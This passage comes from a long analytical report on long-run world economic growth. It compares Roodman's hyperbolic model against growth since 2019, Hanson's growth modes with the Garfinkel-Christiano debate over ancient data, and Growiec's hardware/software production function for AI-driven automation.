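Growth can accelerate even if ideas become harder to find. In Roodman's example, natural resources have a weight of 0.1 in production, and the inputs that grow with output have a combined weight of 0.9. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%. Reinvesting the gain enlarges those inputs, which adds another 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on, up to 10% in all. Research spending rises with output, so growth speeds up as long as β, the percentage by which a 1% gain in technology raises the cost of the next one, is below 10. Roodman puts β at about 4, using Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' measurements of American research.

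This argument depends heavily on population responding to output. If it no longer does, only capital and skills are left in the feedback loop, with a combined weight of 0.6. A 1% improvement in technology then eventually raises output by 2.5%, and a β of 4 is more than enough to prevent an explosion. The economy can settle into steady growth at a rate tied to population growth. Roodman's example avoids this outcome because population stays in the loop, and because any investment that richer parents shift away from having more children goes into education.

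He replies to the idea that population growth sets a steady pace by pointing out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person hardly changed. That is a puzzle for the theory, but it isn't direct evidence that the full loop still operates.

### From explosion to collapse

A fixed supply of natural resources slows growth in Roodman's model without preventing the explosion, but output can collapse if production uses resources up. In another simulation, he let resources renew themselves by 0.1% a year and made production deplete them. At first the renewal helped, and the take-off came about 1,000 years sooner. But as output soared, depletion overtook renewal and the stock of resources plunged. Production in the model is impossible without resources, so output fell almost to zero.

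The collapse occurs partly because the model assumes that production does the same damage per unit of output however scarce resources become, and that people never switch to cleaner energy or invest in repairing the damage. Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic. Still, it shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without predicting infinite output, so that prediction isn't a good reason to reject all such models.

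Output cannot become infinite, because the energy that reaches the economy from the sun and the Earth's interior is limited. Roodman follows Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001) in taking a singularity as a sign that a system is approaching a change of regime. He concludes that if the long-run pattern continues, the economy could undergo another very large acceleration, most plausibly through AI. More generally, he thinks the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could plunge as well as soar. In his essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he advises treating the infinities as stimulants to the imagination, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast for 2047.

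### The curve against growth since 2019

Enough time has passed to compare the extended curve with what happened next. Without shocks or depreciation, the growth rate is 1/(B × years left). With B at 0.55 and an end date of 2047, there were 21 years left in 2026, so growth should have been

1/(0.55 × 21) = 8.7% a year

Actual growth was well under half of that. In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% that year, after 3.5% in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026). The IMF forecast 3.4% growth for 2027, while the curve requires 9.1%.

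Growth was already below the curve in 2019. Roodman's estimates imply growth of about 7% a year for an economy the size of the world's that year, but his own data show 2.9%. Between 2019 and 2026 the curve rises by 69%. In the IMF's *3Q World Economic Outlook* (2026), the fund's chief economist put growth in recent years at around 3.3%. Seven years at that rate would raise output by only 26%, and even that overstates the increase because it leaves out the slump of 2020.

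This test is approximate, mainly because 2047 is the middle of a wide range of dates. On a curve that ends in 2063, the late end of Roodman's range, growth in 2026 would be 4.9%, which is still too high. The full model also allows for shocks, and with shocks as large as Roodman estimates, growth as slow as the world has had since 2019 falls at roughly the 15th to 20th percentile of the model's predictions, which is low but unremarkable. The measurements also differ, since the IMF's figure for 2026 is a forecast and Roodman values output in 1990 dollars, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than five percentage points.

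The data since 2019 are strong evidence against the smooth curve but only mild evidence against the random model. Restarting the random model from the 2026 economy, with Roodman's estimates unchanged, moves the median end date from 2047 to about 2050. Another decade of 3% growth would delay it further. A forecast that keeps adjusting is hard to refute, so the run of low observations is better evidence against the model than any single missed date.

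### What an outside view can show

An outside view usually draws on many separate cases. Someone planning a railway, for example, can look up how long a hundred other railways took to build. But there is only one world economy, and Roodman's preferred estimates rest on 35 observations of it. His simulations produce thousands of alternative histories, but they all follow the equation he fitted to the actual history, so they add no evidence about whether the equation is right. The ancient figures may also be too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel argues.

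Roodman's model also leaves out the reason to expect a break with the past. For most of the record, a larger economy meant more people, and more people meant more inventors. With only one variable, the model can't represent that this link has weakened, or that machines might begin to do the inventors' work. The curve up to 2019 would look the same whether or not AI later restores the feedback between economic growth and invention, so anyone who expects it to needs evidence about AI.

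The long record is more useful as a warning against assuming that growth rates stay constant. In 1700, a forecaster who projected the growth of the previous century would have expected GWP to rise by about 16% by 1820. It rose by 87%. Roodman's model, fitted to the data up to 1700, would have assigned a rise that large a probability of only about 5%.

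## Was history a smooth acceleration or a series of separate jumps?

Roodman's model predicts too little growth during the Industrial Revolution and too much in recent decades. One possible reason is that growth stays near one rate for a very long time, then jumps to a much higher rate and stays there, rather than speeding up smoothly.

In a model he built between 1998 and 2000, Robin Hanson described history as a sequence of growth modes, periods in which the economy grows exponentially at a roughly constant rate. Nearly all the acceleration therefore happens in the transitions between modes.

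### Adding exponentials together

The simplest version of the model treats the world economy as the sum of several sectors, each growing at its own constant rate. Suppose one sector starts at 1,000 and doubles every 1,000 years, while another starts at 1 and doubles every 100 years. At first the total grows at almost exactly the slow sector's rate. After about 1,100 years the fast sector overtakes the slow one, and from then on the total grows at close to the fast sector's rate.

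In the May 2000 revision of his paper, Hanson needed four such terms to fit his 54 data points. Three correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The fourth doubles every 58 years and has no obvious meaning. Hanson thought the fit needed it only because a plain sum switches between modes too abruptly to match the Industrial Revolution.

His second version, which he preferred, has three terms and lets the modes affect each other. It combines two modes, x and y, with the formula

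C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, total output is the sum of the two modes' outputs. When a is above 1, total output is less than the sum, as it might be if the modes competed for the same land and workers. Hanson calls this substitution. When a is below 1, total output is more than the sum because each mode makes the other more productive, which Hanson calls complementarity. If x and y are both 1, for example, total output is about 1.4 when a is 2, and 4 when a is 0.5.

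The power a also determines how long a transition takes. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on y is y^a/(x^a + y^a). If a is large, this weight changes quickly as y overtakes x. If a is close to 0, the ratio of y to x has to grow by a large factor before the weight changes much.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest from | Doubling time, preferred version | Largest from |
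|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (no clear meaning) | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's estimate of a is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. With these values, the weight on farming rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, less than three of farming's own doublings. The weight on industry takes about 430 years to make the same rise, or 68 of industry's doublings. In this version, the Industrial Revolution reaches its halfway point only in 2020, and growth should keep speeding up until the economy doubles every 6.3 years, which is faster than the world economy has ever grown.

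Hanson thinks the two values make sense because farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming. But he admits that a literal reading is awkward, because much of the modern non-farming economy would have to count as part of the old mode.

Hanson's plain sum has an average error of 1.8% and his preferred version 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison unfairly favours the growth modes, since each of Hanson's versions has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. The remaining errors also come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so they aren't independent. Hanson also fitted his curves directly to dates, the approach that Roodman criticises in earlier work.

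### Why a faster mode would start late

Any theory of growth modes has to explain why the faster mode didn't start earlier. Roodman objects that the plain sum, taken literally, implies that every economic revolution began among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. The sum gives absurd numbers even for much more recent dates. If the 15-year term is extrapolated back from 1903, its value in about 1400 is already smaller than the output of one person living at subsistence.

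Hanson thinks a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. *Growth Mode Jump Example*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, gives a case from prehistory. Skills tend to decay in an isolated group, but groups that live close enough together can copy one another's improvements. Once population density passes the point where copying outweighs decay, art and complex tools can start to accumulate. Chance could also play a part, if a larger economy produces more attempts at finding a new mode.

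Hanson also looked for activities that grew at the new pace before the whole economy did. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. He takes this as a weak hint that networks of specialists sharing knowledge set the industrial mode apart.

### A next mode that doubles in weeks

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next jump will resemble the earlier ones. In his preferred version, the economy's doubling time fell from 224,000 years to 909, a factor of about 246, and then to 6.3 years, a factor of about 144. He adds an earlier transition from animal evolution, in which the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, roughly 150 times the doubling time of the hunting economy. Dividing 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by factors like these gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

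That range comes from the May 2000 version, and Hanson gave different estimates at other times. When he announced his first results in *Long-Run Growth Trends* in June 1998, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years, starting within about 50 years. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he says the evidence only weakly suggests a doubling time "measured in days" within the next century.

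To estimate when the next jump would come, Hanson counted how many times the economy had doubled under each mode before the next one took over. World product doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming. By 2000 it had already doubled 9.2 times under industry, so by this rule the next mode was overdue. He therefore tried other rules, including one that counts how many times each mode's own term doubled while it was the largest. The table gives the results in the May 2000 version.

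| Version and rule | Next doubling time | Date, if like an earlier economic mode | Date, if like brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, doublings of world product | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| Preferred version, doublings of world product | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| Preferred version, doublings of the mode's own term | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

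Within the preferred version, the speeds agree to within a factor of two, but the dates span 144 years, and two of them had passed before Hanson published them. The speed is also more stable than the date in a test on older data. With only figures up to 1900, the preferred version gives industry a doubling time of 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, but it moves the halfway point of the transition from 2020 to 2060. As a result, it forecasts 22-fold growth between 1900 and 2000, but world product in Hanson's data grew 37-fold. The plain sum is much closer, forecasting 35-fold growth.

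Once a jump began, it would be quick. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. These are relative increases in a rate of only a few percent, so they would be hard to notice. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

Roodman points out that the same reasoning could extend to later modes. If each mode lasts nine doublings and is 150 times faster than the one before, a mode that doubles every two weeks would last about four months, and its successor less than a day. These times add up to a finite total, so a long enough sequence of exponential modes also reaches infinity at a finite date. Hanson expects physical limits to end the sequence first, probably within a few decades of the next jump.

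### How much two jumps can show

The close agreement between the speeds is weaker evidence than it looks, because brain size isn't economic output and so only two of the three jumps are economic. If those two are random draws from a normal distribution of jump sizes (measured in doublings of speed), a 90% prediction range for the next doubling time is about 21 hours to about six months.

The starting point of 6.3 years is also doubtful, because the economy is only supposed to reach that doubling time in the future. If output in the industrial mode really doubles every 20 years, roughly as GWP has done lately, the last jump shrinks from a factor of 144 to 45, and the next doubling time comes out between one and five months. The plain sum gives even longer doubling times, of up to four years, because it splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller jumps.

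A comparable jump would be dramatic whatever the exact number, since even four years would be far faster than anything the world economy has done. The assumption that such a jump will happen is much weaker. Two past jumps show that such changes are possible, but not how often they happen or whether any more remain. Hanson makes his forecast conditional on faster growth modes being possible.

Hanson later looked for support in archaeology. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that his model predicts smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in behaviour around 50,000 years ago. He cites stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds suggest that the skills developed gradually,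 but they don't measure economic growth. The prediction also fits badly with his own May 2000 estimates, in which growth stays close to the hunting rate until about 8000 BC and then changes quickly.

### Where the ancient figures come from

Hanson's average error of 1.7% is far smaller than the uncertainty in his data. Roodman's margins of error for population, which come from a database that climate modellers use, are 1% either way for 2000, 5% for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

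For populations before 10,000 BC, Kremer and Roodman rely on the ecologist Edward Deevey, who in 1960 multiplied a guess at population density by the area people inhabited. For 300,000 BC, he multiplied 0.012 people per square kilometre by 85 million square kilometres to get about 1 million people. Hanson dismissed these figures as old speculations and substituted 10,000 people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC.

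Roodman doubts that the replacements are any better. The earlier one comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population that people today descend from, which can be much smaller than the number alive at the time. The later one seems to contain an arithmetic error, since the density and area in its source multiply to 9.65 million people, not half a million. The corrected figure would be more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC, leaving no growth over most of the hunting era. Hanson's doubling time for hunters is also very close to what steady growth from 10,000 people in two million BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC would give, so the whole hunting mode depends on little more than those two population estimates.

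For the period from 10,000 BC onwards, most authors use Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Kremer used it, and De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* (1998) takes its population figures from Kremer. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose income estimates underlie most long-run series, also drew heavily on the atlas for years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

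De Long wrote that using another source would have made no difference, because all the long-run population estimates he had found were close together. One exception was a figure for 5000 BC about eight times as high as the others. But this agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, since Roodman finds that authors have largely copied or adjusted one another's numbers.

Estimating output requires estimating income as well as population, and there is even less evidence for income. Nobody tried to estimate a nation's income systematically until at least the seventeenth century, according to Asterisk's *GDP*. De Long relied on a pattern in data from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He applied this relationship to ancient population growth to infer ancient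 income, so his early output figures are derived from population figures, not from separate evidence of income.

De Long's method does badly when checked against Maddison's later estimates. It shows average income rising from $404 in the year 1 to $494 in 1000, while Maddison shows it falling from $467 to $453. Roodman's own assumption, that income and population rose together between the dates with good figures, is also wrong in places. In his series, average income falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

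Researchers are still revising estimates of past incomes. Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* reprints an excerpt in which the economic historian Emanuele Felice reports that European income per person in 1500 was probably above $1,000, compared with Maddison's estimate of $771. That would mean income grew faster in the late Middle Ages and slower between 1500 and 1800, making the rise more gradual. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, written by a historian of the ancient world, questions the idea that income per person stayed flat until 1800.

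The modern figures in the series also involve judgement. De Long's preferred series, which Hanson used, adds an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for new and better goods that ordinary statistics miss. If this is spread evenly, it doubles the growth of each century, so the 37-fold rise in the twentieth century would be about 18-fold without it. Roodman left the adjustment out because goods also improved before 1800 and he couldn't tell by how much. De Long still introduces his long-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses" in *WEEK 2* (2026), his notes for a graduate course.

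### The case for a single jump

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel examines whether such data can support a steady acceleration. He compares two explanations of the Industrial Revolution. In the first, the same process drove growth from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and growth gradually sped up as population rose. In the second, the process itself changed over a few centuries, which he calls a phase transition. Both allow for rapid acceleration after 1700, so distinguishing them requires data from before then.

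Garfinkel fitted the equation

growth rate of P = a·P^b

where P is population and b is the scale effect. Starting in 10,000 BC and adding later observations one at a time, he found no b significantly above 0, the value for exponential growth, until about 1750. With data up to 1700, his range for b is roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That rules out growth in strict proportion to population, where b is 1, but it comes close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for GWP.

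The result also depends on how much weight each period gets. When Garfinkel weighted periods by their length, b was significantly above 0 for most end dates. But this came mainly from one observation, the period from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when farming began. Without it, b was again indistinguishable from 0 until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

A single jump in growth also produces a positive b, so including the Industrial Revolution doesn't settle whether growth accelerated smoothly. An economy with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would pass the test. Kremer's estimate of a scale effect near 1 over the whole record is therefore much weaker evidence for a smooth curve than it first appears.

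Garfinkel also looked at studies that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough measure of regional population. Many of their graphs show a short burst of growth, which the studies often attribute to intensive farming, followed by a flat or falling population. He read these patterns off published graphs without analysing the data, and thought there was about a one in three chance that they were useless for this question.

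His other evidence comes from economic history. Most of the prominent economic historians he read treat the Industrial Revolution as a break with the past. It began in Britain, while China, with perhaps 30 times as many people, made negligible technological progress. Differences in institutions can also matter far more than population size. South Korea's economy has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's. These comparisons suggest that population alone can't explain growth, although Kremer's model doesn't predict which country will take off first.

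### The replies

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano, who had argued for hyperbolic growth in a post of his own, accepted much of the criticism of the data. He agreed that the evidence of acceleration between antiquity and the Middle Ages depends heavily on the population figure for the year 1.

Whether Kremer's figures show growth speeding up depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. In his data, population rises from 170 million in the year 1 to 425 million in 1500, a factor of 2.5. At that pace it would have grown about 450-fold over the 10,000 years before the year 1, but it grew only 42-fold, so growth seems to have sped up. If 255 million people were alive in the year 1, which is 50% more and well within the margin of error, the later pace would imply only 30-fold growth over the earlier period. Population would actually have grown 64-fold, so growth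 would have slowed down.

Christiano did not think this favoured separate jumps. He argued that removing bad data leaves people with whatever they found plausible beforehand, and that a continuous but noisy acceleration is simpler than three exponentials with many adjustable numbers. He added that growth between 1500 and 2000 looks continuous and that three exponentials fit it terribly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries needn't look like a sum of two exponentials, especially because new methods spread unevenly around the world. American crops such as maize and potatoes also reached Europe and Asia after 1500 and fed a large rise in population. This one-off event makes the underlying pattern harder to see.

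Garfinkel and Christiano also disagreed about what causes a jump. Garfinkel listed seven ways in which farming societies differed from industrial ones, including their energy, transport, education and institutions. Christiano replied that a long list makes a jump harder to explain, because all seven would have to change at about the same time. If they changed at random times, growth would speed up gradually. Garfinkel thought some of the changes had caused others, but found existing accounts of how this happened unsatisfying.

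Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Any b above 0 gives super-exponential growth, so rejecting b = 1 doesn't reject acceleration. He also complained that few people in the debate, Hanson included, had specified how random errors enter their models, which makes it hard to say which pattern fits better. But he accepted that growth may be episodic, because his own model had failed in a way that suggested this, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. He knew of no simple equations that would produce such episodes. Garfinkel pointed to existing models in which an industrial sector overtakes farming once technology is advanced enough.

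The economic historian Anton Howes offered a way to reconcile the two patterns. Each invention, he wrote, gives a boost that fades as the invention spreads. A tractor helps its first users a great deal and later ones less, until every farm has one. Boosts that come close together can look like a smooth curve when added up, while boosts that are far apart look like stagnation. The effect of a boost also depends on the size of the part of the economy it reaches, so a great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would have barely changed total output.

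In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. Even that seems too favorable for the years before 1500, where a plausible error in one population figure can reverse the result. The data since 1500 are better, and they count against a smooth curve, as the errors of Roodman's model show. But they cover only one transition, so they can't show that history as a whole consists of separate growth modes.

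### What each pattern implies now

If growth is hyperbolic, it should already be speeding up, but actual growth is well under half the rate on Roodman's curve. If growth comes in separate modes, the rate can stay flat for a long time and then jump, as it did when farming gave way to industry after more than six thousand years. In that case, decades of steady growth are no evidence that a jump won't happen, which also makes the idea hard to test in advance.

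Hanson's fitted versions give more definite predictions for the present, and they don't do well either. His plain sum implies growth of about 4.7% in 2026. His preferred version implies about 5.9%, rising over the next two centuries towards 11.6%. De Long's allowance for new goods adds roughly 0.7 percentage points a year to the IMF's forecast of 3.1%, so the comparable figure is about 3.8%. That is somewhat below the growth implied by the plain sum and far below that implied by the preferred version.

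The world economy grew about 6% a year around 1965 and has doubled three times since, but it now grows only about 3.5% a year. A commenter on *Hyperbolic growth* calls such a decline unprecedented and suggests that the fastest growth may already be in the past. This is a fair objection to the idea of a smooth acceleration, but a weaker one to the idea of separate growth modes, because hunting and farming each lasted more than seven doublings before a faster mode replaced them.

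Garfinkel thought that two past jumps, taken alone, would make another jump at some unspecified date more likely than not, though the exact odds depend on prior assumptions. Christiano summed up his view of whether the past points to an acceleration soon as "maybe, maybe not".

Even a sudden jump would probably start in a small part of the economy. Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. Before then, its effect on GWP would be easy to mistake for an ordinary good year, so the earliest sign of a new mode would be the sector's own growth.

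## How do revolutions in energy and in information change production?

Hanson's growth modes describe when growth changed pace, but they don't explain how production changed. Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, has a theory of this that starts from physics. All production is physical action, so it needs energy to carry out the action and information about what to do. In his view, each great acceleration came from a revolution in either energy or information.

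*Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) turns this idea into a production function. Hardware is whatever performs the action, including human muscle, machines and computing equipment. Software is whatever supplies the instructions, including human thinking and computer programs such as AI. Labour and capital, the usual categories, each include both hardware and software. A bricklayer, for example, supplies hardware by lifting bricks and software by deciding where to put them.

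### The production function

Growiec and his colleagues write output as

Y = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK))

The first term in the brackets is hardware and the second is software.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | output |
| F | the function that combines hardware and software |
| N | number of workers |
| ζ | physical work per worker, measured in units of machinery |
| K | physical capital, including computers and robots |
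| A | technology, meaning the stock of known instructions |
| h | average skill of a worker |
| χ | share of physical capital that is programmable |
| ψ | how well programs carry out the instructions |

ζN is human physical work, hN is human thinking, and ψχK is the work of programs. Programs grow in line with the computing equipment, χK, because copying a program costs almost nothing. Technology multiplies both human thinking and programs, since they can use the same instructions. If a machine lifts twice as much, Growiec and colleagues count that as more hardware rather than better technology, so technology doesn't multiply hardware.

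The plus signs mean that people and machines can replace each other within each group. Growiec calls it mechanisation when an excavator replaces a labourer digging a trench, and automation when a spreadsheet replaces a clerk working out a sum. Hardware and software can't replace each other in this way, because digging a trench takes both physical work and instructions. F therefore has an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1.

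For example, suppose σ is 0.5, so that output is 1/(1/hardware + 1/software). Three economies each have one worker, who supplies one unit of muscle and one of thinking. Technology is 1 in the farming economy and 100 in the other two, which also have 99 machines each. In the digital economy, each machine supplies a tenth as much thinking as a person.

| Economy | Hardware | Software | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
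| Farming | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Farming, unlimited technology | 1 | unlimited | 1 |
| Industrial | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Industrial, twice the hardware | 200 | 100 | 67 |
| Digital | 100 | 1,090 | 92 |
| Digital, twice the hardware | 200 | 2,090 | 183 |

Doubling the hardware in the industrial economy raises output by only a third, because the amount of thinking stays the same. In the digital economy, it almost doubles output, because the new machines come with their own software.

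### From hunting to computing

*Industry 4.0?* (Growiec, 2023) describes history as a pendulum swinging between hardware and software. Each revolution relieves a shortage of one, and the other eventually becomes scarce.

The first shift was towards software, in a cognitive revolution that Growiec places about 70,000 years ago, when hunter-gatherers became much better at learning. Their only sources of energy were wild food and their own muscles, which limited growth to an almost imperceptible rate.

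Farming relieved the energy shortage about 10,000 years ago, and Hanson estimates that growth became more than 200 times as fast. A scientific revolution around 1550 then improved learning again. But farmers still depended on land and muscle, which became the scarce inputs as knowledge grew. In the production function, output per worker has an upper limit without engines or computers, however advanced technology becomes.

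The equation explains less about this period than the story does. Growiec and colleagues apply it only to a mature farming economy, so it doesn't cover the change from hunting to farming. They also treat land as small compared with muscle, which makes output proportional to the number of workers and removes the crowding on fixed land that keeps incomes down in Kremer's model. De Long's *Enlarging the Bounds of Human Empire* also blames slow growth on oligarchy, a cause unrelated to hardware, because before 1500 elites gained more from exploiting other people than from investing in growth.

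The Industrial Revolution brought machines powered first by steam and later by oil and electricity. Physical capital per worker could grow without limit, and growth in world output rose to 2–3% a year. At first, machines replaced muscle, so physical labour's share of income fell and capital's share rose. But people still had to decide what each machine should do. As machines accumulated faster than know-how, human thinking became the scarce input, and from the late nineteenth century wages and the rewards for education rose.

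This history is a poor guide to what happens when machines can think. Growiec and colleagues point out that machines have already replaced human muscle, as they replaced horses. The displaced workers found jobs that needed thinking, but that is no reason to expect new jobs if machines take over the thinking too.

Programmable computers began to relieve the shortage of thinking on a large scale around 1980. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates that the world's general-purpose computing capacity has since grown by 58% a year, telecommunication capacity by 28% and stored information by 23%. They regard AI as a second wave of this digital revolution, much as electricity was a second wave of the industrial one. People still do many tasks that programs can't, so human thinking remains scarce. If AI removes that limit, computing equipment and the energy to run it should become scarce next.

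The digital revolution has not yet made GWP grow faster, and the acceleration that Growiec describes has happened in computing and data.

### Older models as special cases

Setting some of the symbols to zero turns the production function into models that economists already use. If machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking, ζ and χ are both 0 and the function becomes

Y = F(K, AhN)

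This is the Solow model, in which technology sets the long-run pace of growth in output per worker.

If χ alone is 0, people still supply some muscle, and the function becomes F(ζN + K, AhN). Labour economists use this version to explain why machines tend to replace manual workers but raise the value of skilled ones. The Industrial Revolution begins when K starts to grow from near 0, and the digital revolution begins when χ does.

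When machines can do everything, the contributions of muscle and human thinking become negligible as capital (K) grows. Output is then roughly proportional to K, as in an AK model, and the economy can grow just by building more machines. Capital no longer has the diminishing returns that stop it from driving growth in the Solow model.

The framework is convenient because it includes these models as special cases, so one equation covers several periods. But this doesn't provide new evidence for the framework, since any history that fits a special case also fits the general equation.

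### American data from 1968 to 2019

Growiec and colleagues also tried to measure the four inputs in the United States. They used a database of nearly 1,000 occupations to estimate how much of each job is manual and how much cognitive, and combined these estimates with surveys of hours worked. For capital, they counted buildings as hardware and intellectual property as software. They divided equipment between the two according to who uses it, assuming that workers in more manual jobs use equipment with less software in it.

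Muscle grew by 0.8% a year, machines and human thinking by 2.8% each, and programs by 4.8%. Total software grew by 3.5% a year, about twice as fast as total hardware at 1.8%. The table shows how much each input contributed to economic growth, in percentage points a year. The second version also uses West German data to allow for changes in the tasks within each job.

| Input | Main version | Allowing for changes within jobs |
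|---|---|---|
| Human thinking | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Programs | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| Machines | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Muscle | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Unexplained | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Total growth | 2.71 | 2.71 |

Growiec and colleagues conclude that human capital contributed most, followed by digital software, but in the second version software comes first. Their "human capital" category also includes technological progress. They assume that technology improves by 1.5% a year and count this in both human thinking and software, so it makes up more than half of the 2.8% growth in human thinking.

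The measure of programs is also doubtful. It implies that digital software already made up about 43% of American capital in 1968, twelve years before Growiec dates the start of the digital revolution. The method probably counts a lot of ordinary equipment as software because office workers used it.

The tiny unexplained remainder doesn't show that the model fits well, because the researchers chose its parameters partly to match average growth. They set seven parameters to roughly match the averages of economic growth, labour's share of income and the extra pay for cognitive work. They also ruled out values that made the last two fluctuate implausibly.

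With the chosen values, muscle and machines are perfect substitutes, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between hardware and software is 0.83. Between human thinking and programs, σ is only 0.36, so programs have mostly needed people to work alongside them. This tightly limits the gains from partial automation. Starting from the average levels of 1968–2019, unlimited programs with no change in the other inputs would raise total software by 22% and output by about 12%.

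The contribution of programs weakened after the mid-2000s, and Growiec and colleagues suggest that this may be a pause before a wave of AI-driven automation. But with a σ of 0.36, programs add less as they become more plentiful. Even if they had grown at a constant 4.8% a year, their contribution would have fallen by more than two-thirds between 1968 and 2019.

### Partial and full automation

The future depends mainly on whether machines can do every essential thinking task. In the Obserwator Finansowy interview *The complexity of civilisation is a sign of development*, Growiec gives the example of a process with ten stages. If machines do three of them, people still set the pace at the other seven. Programs can be perfect substitutes for people at each automated stage and still depend on people to complete the whole process.

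*Industry 4.0?* works out the long-run consequences in a model with a constant population, where both production and research use hardware and software. Under full automation, the long-run growth rate is

growth = s × (output per unit of hardware) − δ

Here s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. We assume software is so plentiful that only hardware limits output. Suppose people invest 25% of output and machines lose 5% of their value a year. The economy then grows by about 3% a year if a dollar of hardware produces 33 cents of output a year, and by 20% if it produces a dollar.

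So full automation lets the economy grow through investment alone, but doesn't guarantee fast growth. We can't tell from the American estimates whether growth would be fast. Unlimited software could raise the output of a given amount of hardware up to 61-fold if σ is 0.83, but only up to 3.4-fold if σ is 0.6, a common estimate for capital and labour.

Growiec and colleagues expect output eventually to grow as fast as computing equipment, which they put at 20–30% a year, about ten times the current rate of economic growth. But that range is far below the 58% they cite for computing capacity and closer to their figures for telecommunication and stored information. Computing has also grown quickly because it got cheaper, with the cost of a standard calculation falling by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, while the growth model doesn't include falling machine prices. In the model, the growth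 of computing equipment depends on how much people invest and how much their machines produce, so past trends can't simply be carried forward.

Growth would be explosive if technology could make hardware more productive without limit. Growiec rules this out because, under the laws of physics, any action or computation requires a minimum amount of energy. This limit is a good reason to reject infinite growth but a weaker reason to reject decades of acceleration, since he and his colleagues accept that computers can still become more efficient.

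According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same framework, fully automating either production or research alone is enough for the faster kind of growth. If machines do all the research, technology can improve fast enough to make up for the shortage of human thinking in production.

Under partial automation, people remain essential, but growth can continue through what Growiec calls a dual growth engine. Better technology makes human thinking more productive, which raises output. People invest part of the extra output in laboratories, computers and other research capital, which helps them produce more technology. Technology and research capital can then grow at the same steady rate, even if the population doesn't grow.

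This source of growth works only if new ideas don't get harder to find. Growiec's model requires an exponent φ to be at least 1. When human thinking limits research, φ equals 1 − β in this report's notation, so β must be 0 or less. Roodman estimates β at about 4. If that figure carries over to this model, technology grows only with the fourth root of time, so each doubling takes 15 times as long as all the progress before it. If people also forget old knowledge faster than they replace it, growth eventually stops.

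The results also depend on how existing knowledge affects research. *Industry 4.0?* assumes that it makes only the software in research more productive, while *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth* (Growiec, 2025) lets it raise the productivity of research as a whole. In the second model, if existing knowledge helps research at all, the formula for long-run growth is the same under partial automation as under full automation. The claim that only full automation can speed up growth therefore depends on a modeling choice that nobody has tested.

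### Could the account prove wrong?

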